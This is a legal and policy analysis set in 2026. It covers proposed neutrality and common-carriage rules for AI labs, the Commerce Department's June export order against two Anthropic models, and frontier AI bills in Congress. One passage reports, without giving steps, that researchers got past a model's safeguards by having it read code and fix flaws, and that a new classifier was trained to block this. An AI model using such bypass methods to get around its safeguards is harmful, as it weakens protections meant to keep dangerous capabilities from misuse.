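The rule would bind anyone who offers a foundation model, however small the company. The draft defines the term so loosely that it would cover a spam filter, and Congress would have to tighten the definition. The paper leaves the choice of enforcer open, suggesting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new agency, perhaps alongside state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. It favors an act of Congress over an FTC rule, which would certainly be challenged in court, and over antitrust suits, which would have to proceed lab by lab.

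Strictly speaking, the draft contains no duty to serve. It is modeled on section 202 of the Communications Act, which bars discrimination, and not on section 201, which requires telephone companies to provide service on reasonable request. A lab that sold its model to no outside developers would comply. The draft therefore shares a weakness with current antitrust law, since both give a lab that wants to keep its freedom a reason never to start selling to its rivals.

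In February, *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposed a narrower rule that would bind only labs that had become bottlenecks in inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A lab would qualify if it competed with apps that depend on its model, those apps could not switch without real cost, and it could give them worse service without changing its prices.

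Such a lab would have to give outside developers the same quality of service as its own apps, on fair and reasonable terms. It would also have to keep records of how its assistant chooses among outside tools. If someone asked the assistant to book a flight, for example, the records would show which booking services it had considered and whether a commercial deal had affected the choice.

Under Besanson and Celani's proposal, auditors would compare the service the lab's own apps receive with the service outside customers receive, allowing for region, load and price. They might flag a difference of more than 15% in the slowest response times, or in how often the lab denies requests, if it lasted over a seven-day window and the lab had no documented, objective reason for it. Penalties would depend on the lab's revenue from inference, but Besanson and Celani do not name an enforcer.

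The think tank Brookings published several articles on the same theme. Its March article on labs that compete with their customers backed the Vanderbilt rule. In May, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) asked Congress and state legislatures to enact neutrality rules that would bar a lab from cutting off a customer for competing with it elsewhere, and from using customers' data to build copycat products.

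Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, had made a broader case in a January speech, which Brookings published as *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). He wanted openness in data and computing power as well as models, but did not draft a rule. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* uses the history of telecommunications law to argue for an expert agency.

vrypan (2026) makes the broadest claim in a July blog post, *LLMs should be common carriers*. The post compares labs to telephone companies, which could charge for calls but could not decide who made them or what services people built on the network. On this view, a customer who pays for an answer may use it for any lawful purpose, including distillation. vrypan mentions no exceptions and does not say who would enforce the duty.

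vrypan would also let labs charge whatever the market will bear, and expects prices to rise. But a lab that can set any price may not need to refuse anyone, and vrypan does not propose the rate regulation that usually accompanies a carrier's duties. The telephone comparison has another weakness. A telephone company carries its customers' words, while a lab's model composes the answer.

### When a lab gains by giving rivals worse service

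All these proposals assume that a lab with its own apps will be tempted to hold back competing ones. That isn't obvious, because the competing apps are also paying customers. In April Besanson (2026), in a second paper titled *The Inference Bottleneck*, built a mathematical model of the choice. A lab sells access to its AI model and also sells an app. It decides how good a service to give its own app and how good a service to give its rivals' apps. The main result depends on these quantities:

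- α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model, as opposed to the app maker's own work.
- m is the lab's profit margin on its own app.
- S is the market share of the lab's app, and r is the share of each rival app.
- p is the price a rival pays for access.
- ρ is the probability that a rival buys access, and η measures how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service.
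- q is the quality of service that rivals get, from 0 to 1.

The lab gives its rivals worse service than its own app if:

α × m × S × (1 − S + r) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the profit the lab's app gains from customers who prefer it because it works better or its rivals work worse. The right side is the access revenue the lab loses when poor service drives rivals away. The size of the quality gap is the difference between the two sides, divided by a measure of how costly good service is to provide.

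The paper applies this to Google, with α at 0.80, m at 0.40 and 20 rivals. For every lab it sets p at 0.15, ρ and η at 0.5, and the cost measure at 1. It gives no market share for Google's app. If Google has 50%, the figure most favorable to the theory, and the rivals have 2.5% each, the left side is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.525, or 0.084. On the right, 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.0375, and the paper's equation for q gives about 0.19, so the right side is about 0.20.

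The condition fails, so with these numbers Google would lose more than it gained by degrading its rivals' service. Besanson reports the opposite, a gap of about 0.27 in favor of Google's own app. No market share can produce that gap, because the left side never exceeds 0.084 and the right side is at least 0.0375 even if rivals get perfect service, which limits the gap to about 0.05. With a 50% share, Google would gain from degrading rivals' service only if the price of access were below about 0.03, less than a fifth of the value the paper uses.

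The reasoning behind the model is more useful than its numbers. A lab has more to gain from holding back rivals when its own app is very profitable, and less when access is expensive or rivals can easily leave. The paper estimates that Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers, which by this reasoning suggests it has a strong reason to treat most of them well. Coding is the most likely exception because Claude Code is a large business that competes with Anthropic's own customers. As of April, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic had given Claude Code better service.

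An extension of the model covers a lab that treats developers well until they have built their products around its model, and then lets the service decline. This would be difficult to detect because, as Besanson acknowledges, an ordinary capacity shortage would look much the same from outside. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately.

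The model's most serious limitation is that it has only one lab. In reality, an app maker that gets poor service from Anthropic can switch to OpenAI or Google. The model treats this as part of η, without representing the competitors or their prices. It also assumes that all rival apps are alike. Besanson set several values by judgment and describes the results as a rough comparison of risks, not estimates.

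Even so, the paper concludes that Google and OpenAI already meet all its tests for regulation, including "demonstrated discrimination". Nobody had systematically measured their service gaps, so the paper used the gaps the model predicted. A regulator would need real measurements, for instance from sending identical requests through a lab's app and its developer interface over several months.

### Competition, capacity and safety

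The main objection to a neutrality rule is that app makers can already get models from other suppliers. Brookings made this point in March, even while supporting the rule. If the other big labs also refuse to supply an app maker, it can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that others can run it.

Ramzanali and Rajan acknowledge some evidence that open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. Brookings gives the example of GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which in March was about as good at coding as American models and cost far less. Startups and independent developers welcomed such models, but developers at large companies made little use of them.

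A small gap in ability between models hardly matters to a company that makes a customer service chatbot. It matters much more to a company that makes a coding tool and whose competitors all offer the newest models, since programmers can switch tools in an afternoon. Some American companies also have customers who won't accept a Chinese model, which leaves them with fewer alternatives.

Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a lab can do lasting damage during a short lead, because the apps it favors may permanently take customers from rivals. Wheeler adds that closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper. He blames lock-in, but the figures could also mean that customers think the closed models are better. The objection seems right for most apps at the moment. It is a good argument for binding only labs that auditors have found to be bottlenecks, but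 a weaker argument against having any rule.

**Scarce computing capacity** was one of Anthropic's reasons for cutting off Windsurf. A neutrality rule would limit how a lab shares out a shortage. Under the Vanderbilt draft, a lab that was 10% short of capacity could cut everyone by 10% or raise its prices, but it could not cut Windsurf and spare Claude Code.

A lab might fairly object that it bought the chips partly for its own products and would buy fewer if it had to share them with competitors. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court raised the same concern about investment. The lab could reduce the problem by selling guaranteed capacity in advance to any buyer, including its own app division. The rule would also let it move chips from serving customers to training its next model, provided that the loss of capacity affected all its customers equally.

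Under a duty to serve, a lab could still set safety limits that apply to every customer, because such limits do not discriminate. It could, for example, forbid all customers to use its model for mass surveillance. The difficult cases arise when a lab gives a dangerous capability to some customers and refuses it to others. The lab may have a good safety reason, or it may be using safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor.

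Besanson's April paper proposes a sensible way to tell these apart. A lab that restricts its best model would have to publish its reason, give access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the conditions for a wider release. If it did all three, regulators would presume the restriction was lawful. The lab would have to commit to an explanation before it knew which competitor would complain.

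vrypan's rule would remove contractual limits on lawful uses altogether. Some lawful uses are harmful, as Anthropic argued about surveillance with commercially available data. But the rule covers what customers do with answers they have already bought. It would not make a model answer a question that the lab had trained it to decline.

### Speech and compensation

Labs would probably argue that a duty to serve violates the First Amendment, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). That decision concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted large social media companies from removing or demoting posts. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that arranging a feed is a form of expression, and that Texas could not override a company's choices in order to get a better balance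 of views.

A lab could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to discuss some subjects and avoid others. It is uncertain how far *Moody* supports this argument, because the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Barrett questioned whether a company is expressing itself when it leaves the decisions to an AI system.

The Vanderbilt draft largely avoids the question because it doesn't change what a model says. If Anthropic had to sell Windsurf the same Claude that it sold to Cursor, Claude would give the same answers as before. Such a duty resembles the one in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, in which the Court treated a requirement to admit military recruiters as a rule about conduct. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a First Amendment challenge to the FCC's net neutrality rules, reasoning that broadband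 providers merely carry other people's speech. But a lab does more than that, and Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, thought even the broadband rules were unconstitutional.

A rule on price, speed and access would therefore probably survive, but a rule that made a lab retrain its model to remove refusals a customer disliked would be much closer to what Texas did.

Labs might also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Their best precedent is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. However, the Court distinguished farms from businesses open to the public, such as shopping centers. A lab that sells access to thousands of developers looks more like a shopping center.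 It would also set its own prices under the neutrality proposals, so its customers would already be paying for what they used.

Price controls would strengthen the labs' claim for compensation, because courts have long held that the government cannot set a utility's rates so low that it denies investors a fair return. A right to distill would also strengthen it, since a competitor could use that right to copy some of the labs' research results. vrypan answers that labs could charge enough to cover this loss. If they were free to do so, their claim would probably fail.

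### Five refusals under the proposed rules

The proposals would lead to very different results in the kinds of dispute that labs have already had.

| Who the lab refuses | Vanderbilt draft | *Inference Bottleneck* papers | vrypan's common carriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival app maker | Must treat it like other app makers | Must do so only if the lab is a bottleneck | Must serve it, at any price |
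| A Chinese-owned company | May refuse | No stated exception | No stated exception |
| A military user who wants no limits | May keep limits that apply to everyone | Probably the same | May not limit lawful uses by contract |
| A researcher building a competing model | Unclear | Unclear | Must allow it, including distillation |
| An unvetted buyer of a cyber-capable model | May probably refuse | May refuse if the access program meets three conditions | No stated exception |

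Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut off the rival app maker Windsurf under their rule. A court might be less sure, because the rule's key phrase comes from telephone law. In 2003 the same Washington appeals court upheld an FCC decision that Verizon Wireless could give better deals to customers who haggled. The FCC had reasoned that this was not unreasonable discrimination in a competitive market. A lab with two large competitors would cite that case.

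Windsurf would have done worse under the approach in the April paper, *Inference Bottleneck*. Anthropic's coding business would only be monitored until someone measured a gap in service, and by then Windsurf might have lost its customers.

The Vanderbilt exception for foreign adversaries would easily cover **the Chinese-owned company**. Its definition comes from the 2024 law against TikTok and includes businesses with at least 20% ownership from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Anthropic's rule applies only above 50%, so the exception would let a lab refuse many more companies than Anthropic does. Besanson and Celani allow for differences in risk between customers, which might justify refusing a company that Chinese law could compel to share data. vrypan's proposal would protect even the distillation that American agencies complained about in September.

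A nondiscrimination rule would have done little for the Pentagon, which wanted more than equal treatment. Anthropic applied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to every customer, so the Pentagon would have had an argument only if Anthropic had lifted them for a similar customer, such as an intelligence agency. Common carriage would have given Hegseth what he asked for, because the dispute was about two contract clauses restricting uses that the Pentagon considered lawful.

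The proposals are least clear about **the researcher building a competing model**. In January, Anthropic blocked xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's role as a gatekeeper, but their draft doesn't mention distillation or competing models. Anthropic could argue that a company training a rival to Claude is not similarly situated to one writing invoicing software. The researcher would answer that the rule should prevent Anthropic from refusing customers because they compete with it.

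Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would probably allow Fable 5's limit on help with frontier model development. Anthropic applied the limit to every outside user, and only its own staff could use the full model for that work. Ramzanali and Rajan write that neutrality should extend to a lab's own uses, but their draft protects only "customers", and a lab's researchers are not its customers.

The April paper considered **the unvetted buyer of a cyber-capable model** and found that Anthropic's Glasswing program met the three conditions. Anthropic had stated its purpose, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and promised a wider release once it had adequate safeguards. This assessment was generous, because the paper's own test requires a lab to admit everyone with a comparable need, and Anthropic had named only one bank.

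A second bank could use either approach to ask why it had to wait when JPMorganChase did not, a question Anthropic does not have to answer today. Anthropic might have a good answer, such as the damage that an attack on JPMorganChase could do.

### What lawmakers have taken up

No legislature or regulator appears to have adopted a neutrality rule for AI models. The closest existing law is the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services such as search engines and app stores. For example, a gatekeeper must not rank its own products above competitors' in search results.

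AI models are not on the DMA's list of covered services. ICLE, an American law and economics center, points out that the EU cannot designate a company for its AI unless the AI fits a category already on the list. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes two ways the DMA could still apply. A chatbot might count as a "virtual assistant", which is on the list, or a gatekeeper might build AI into a service that the DMA already covers. Either could affect ChatGPT or Google Search, but a developer would need a further argument to claim a right to buy access to a model.

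The European Commission published its first review of the DMA on April 28. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reported that AI and cloud computing had drawn the most comment in the consultation, with broad support for applying the law to both. MLex's *AI and cloud warrant further DMA scrutiny, EU’s review report says* (2026) reported that the Commission made both a priority for scrutiny. But the Commission decided not to expand the law to cover generative AI services, a decision Ramzanali and Wheeler noted with regret.

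Cloud computing is already on the list. *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Commission was preparing preliminary findings that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services qualified as gatekeepers. Any duties would fall on the cloud companies, so a developer who bought Claude through Amazon could not use those duties to make Anthropic supply it.

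The DMA might even help the labs. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, the Commission opened proceedings on the search data Google must share with competitors, including whether AI chatbot providers should be eligible to receive it.

On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and give access to data. The designation does not require OpenAI to sell its models. It could still matter for neutrality, because search engines are also on the DMA's list. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the DMA's usual threshold of 45 million. But a DMA designation on that basis would cover only the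 search feature, not the models OpenAI sells to developers.

In March, Brookings said the US Congress was unlikely to act. The nearest earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act of 2022, would have barred large platforms from favoring their own products, but Congress never passed it. The FTC could try to write a neutrality rule itself, but Besanson and Celani doubt that it would. They cite Melissa Holyoak, who as an FTC commissioner described the antitrust agencies as "enforcers, not regulators".

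On October 1, Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced a bill that would require every AI company to have a public charter to operate in the country, Common Dreams reported in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026). Congress could make a duty to serve a condition of such a charter, as legislatures once did with railroads.

Most of the other activity in Congress has been about safety. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, which could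 prevent the state neutrality rules that Ramzanali and Wheeler want.

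## Government limits on whom labs may serve (June to December 2026)

On June 12, 2026, while Ramzanali, Rajan and others were arguing that labs should have to serve more customers, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, and most customers did not get them back until July. Since then, the government has relied on agreements that labs are formally free to refuse, while members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the government block a model outright.

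### The order of June 12

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the two models came out. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that it needed an "individually-validated license" to export the models and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) says it was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

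Export law does not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign. A French engineer with a green card in Anthropic's San Francisco office could therefore keep using Mythos 5, but one on a work visa could not. Anthropic's own ownership rule excluded companies under Chinese control, but it had never restricted access based on the nationality of a customer's employees.

This is also why Anthropic cut off Americans. A lab can check who owns a business when the business opens an account. To obey the June order, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship and immigration status of every person using Claude, including through other companies' apps. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Guessing would have been legally risky because a willful violation of the export-control statute carries up to 20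 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the government can impose civil penalties even for an honest mistake.

Customers faced a smaller version of the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on their users' nationality. An employer that applies such controls badly can violate anti-discrimination law. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks discriminated against noncitizen workers.

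### How a chat in Ohio can count as an export

The main statute on exports of commercial technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. For example, the drawings for an advanced chip may need a license just as the chip does.

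The bureau usually creates a license requirement by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which is confidential and takes effect at once. It has done this fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters normally concern particular buyers and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

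The regulations treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a chip designer in Texas shows drawings to a colleague from India who is there on a work visa, that counts as an export to India, since the colleague now has the information and could take it home. If sending the drawings to India requires a license, the designer needs one before showing them to the colleague.

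Lutnick's letter applied both ideas to Anthropic's models, so the company needed a license to serve a customer in Mumbai or an Indian student in Ohio.

### Does remote use fit the law?

The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern would get the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the use of this rule odd, because it covers a defined set of countries and the order covered all foreign nationals.

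The government's partial answer is that a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Singapore. That justifies looking beyond Chinese addresses, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian nurse was a greater risk than an American one, since a spy can hide behind an American's account too.

A harder problem for the government is that customers don't receive the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

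The case for controlling the weights is strong. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy, so emailing them to Toronto would export the technology itself. The same applies to a cloud company keeping a copy of Fable 5 in Frankfurt. Letting a foreign employee in San Francisco open the files would probably be a deemed export. But an ordinary user sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and never sees the weights.

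Treating access itself as an export is much more difficult. In 2016 the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. That suggests the House did not think existing law already covered such use, although one chamber's opinion does not settle what an older statute means.

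Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract much of a model's ability without access to the weights. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule still excludes the finished program. Distillation also takes many prompts, so it is a better reason to restrict bulk use than to stop a student from asking one question.

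The theory about answers comes closest to the government's worry. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign customer, that answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. But most answers are ordinary material such as recipes and spreadsheets, and Lutnick's letter imposed the license requirement on the two models by name. To defend a total ban under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

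Commerce therefore probably had authority over foreign employees who could open the weights, but its authority over ordinary users was doubtful. The department also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for such technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

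A lab would have trouble getting a court to decide any of this. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the general statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies, so a lab would have to argue that Commerce had gone entirely beyond its powers or had violated the Constitution. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that using a model remotely is not a release. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic had obeyed the order within hours, as almost any company would if its executives could go to prison for disobeying.

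### Three accounts of the motive

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

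Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described a much smaller problem. It said officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later found in tests that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5.

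Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim was easy to check, and dozens of security professionals made the same point in an open letter. They also complained that the order had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

The third account is that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. The two were already in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) quotes an Axios report that Anthropic had made matters worse by dismissing the Amazon report in a blog post and then enlisting a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", and concludes that this was why the models were offline. But Anthropic apparently did both things after the letter arrived, so they might explain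 why officials were slow to lift the order, but not why they issued it.

Officials probably acted out of alarm at a report from a company they trusted, before anyone had carefully compared Fable 5 with models already on the market. Their bad relationship with Anthropic may have made them less patient. It seems less likely that they planned to hurt only Anthropic, because by July 1 the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

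Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, reasonably suggests that if a bypass might put dangerous capabilities in foreign hands, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterward. This would justify suspending access for a few days while experts ran the tests. It is a weaker defense of a letter that gives no end date for the suspension and no conditions for lifting it.

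### How access returned

On June 26, Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, letting Anthropic supply the model to a list of approved American organizations. According to Tech Policy Press, the permission also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The government was therefore now approving specific customers instead of barring people by nationality.

On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Many Project Glasswing organizations had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

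Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and set aside significant computing power for government research. It was already doing some of this. But it made these commitments while its best product depended on Lutnick's decision, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary.

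Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute requires an American company to get federal approval to release an AI model.

### Early access and the secret framework

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory approval. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. It works like this:

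1. The National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The lab and the government choose together which trusted partners get the model early.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. All the leading American labs except Meta had already agreed by May to let a Commerce Department center test their models before release. Having the government and the labs choose the partners together was a bigger step. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, it said it had picked the customers itself. Under the framework, a bank that wanted early access might have to persuade federal officials as well as the lab.

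The order binds agencies, not labs. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing one. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including Commerce's power over exports. The order therefore doesn't guarantee that labs won't need permission, and a lab could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

On August 4 the big labs agreed to a framework at the White House, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. In September a coalition asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy makes sense, since a published benchmark for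 hacking ability could help hackers. Secrecy seems harder to justify when it keeps a small lab from knowing whether the framework applies to it, or a hospital from knowing how to become a trusted partner.

A lab that declines to take part faces no penalty under the executive order, but it risks less favorable treatment if officials later have doubts about one of its models. OpenAI faced this choice when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a request, not a license requirement. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but Commerce had just shut down its main competitor's best models, so OpenAI would have had export controls in mind even if officials didn't mention them.

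### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Its "four layers of controls and auditing" include checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it created no legally binding rules.

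The Accord neither blocks nor requires sales, because it concerns how labs supervise themselves. A company that declined to sign would have lost some goodwill at the White House. A company that signs and then does nothing cannot be fined under the Accord, but the Federal Trade Commission might still bring a deception case against it. An obvious case would be a lab that advertised independent audits to banks and never held any.

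The commitments became more specific in early December, when a White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Dario Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". The document mentions future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. If the White House did so, an auditor's report could become a reason to hold back a model.

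### The bills in Congress

Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favoritism. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three bills with a blocking power, and Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the company's draft, which leaked in October.

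| Proposal | How the government could stop a release | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan's revised version) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | The developer would need approval before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, discussion draft) | The commerce secretary could block a release or issue an emergency halt | Government evaluators inside the company |
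| Anthropic's draft | Commerce would have to persuade a federal court | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |

All four could block a sale, but none of them, as described in these comparisons, would make a lab sell to anyone, including Windsurf and the Pentagon. The SAFE AI Act would force labs to let government evaluators test their models, even models meant only for internal use, but the right to test a model does not entitle an agency to use it for its own work.

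The MONITOR Act would change a lab's position most, because the lab could not release a covered model until the regulator approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act, as described, the lab could release the model unless the regulator stepped in. The difference might be smaller in practice, since Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

These bills are mostly about whether a model is safe enough to release, while Lutnick's letter was about who could use it. But a regulator that may refuse approval could also approve a model on the condition that the lab sell it only to vetted security companies, as the government asked OpenAI to do. Congress could prevent this, or at least require published criteria, but only by writing that into the law.

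Anthropic's draft provoked the most criticism. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The three congressional bills would leave stronger state laws in place. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws.

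Hashim thinks the company is protecting itself after an unpredictable administration targeted it. That seems right, but the June order also shows why court review might be useful. Commerce would have had to explain to a judge why Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, and it would probably have lost on the evidence that has become public. But a full hearing might take too long if a model really could help someone shut down a power grid. An emergency order that lapsed within days unless a judge renewed it would largely address both the delay and the lack of review.

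The SAFE AI Act would make emergency halts available almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The bill has one Republican backer, and none of the three bills is law. Unless Congress also narrowed the export-control statute, the old blocking power would remain alongside any new one, and a future commerce secretary who found the new procedure slow could send another letter.

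### Customers who lost the models overnight

Suppose a software company in Toronto began using Fable 5 on June 10. By Saturday morning its requests were failing, and Anthropic could not say when the model would be back. The company could still use Opus 4.8, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and it had relied on Fable 5 for only two days. The disruption would have been far worse if Commerce had acted a year after launch, or against every Claude model at once.

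The company would have had almost no claim against Anthropic. California law, which governs most of Anthropic's standard contracts outside Europe, excuses a party when the law prevents it from performing, even if the contract says otherwise. So a lab cannot fully guarantee that it will keep supplying a foreign customer, however much the customer pays.

If the government ordered Anthropic to stop serving Toronto, the company could still refund a prepaid subscription or contribute to the cost of switching to another model, and a large customer could negotiate for a promise of either. It is more useful to treat such an order as a risk that a contract can partly cover than to conclude, as many did in June, that American labs can no longer be trusted to supply anyone. Foreign buyers of American technology have always faced some risk of export controls and sanctions. Commerce has now extended that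 risk, without notice, to a service that people in friendly countries use every day.

An American customer would have had a slightly better argument, because the order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. Anthropic could have replied that it could not lawfully keep the service open while it had no way to tell who was using it. That reply was convincing on the first night, but would have become less so if the order had lasted for months, since a lab could eventually check the identity documents of at least some business customers. The damages cap in the standard terms would have kept any award small.

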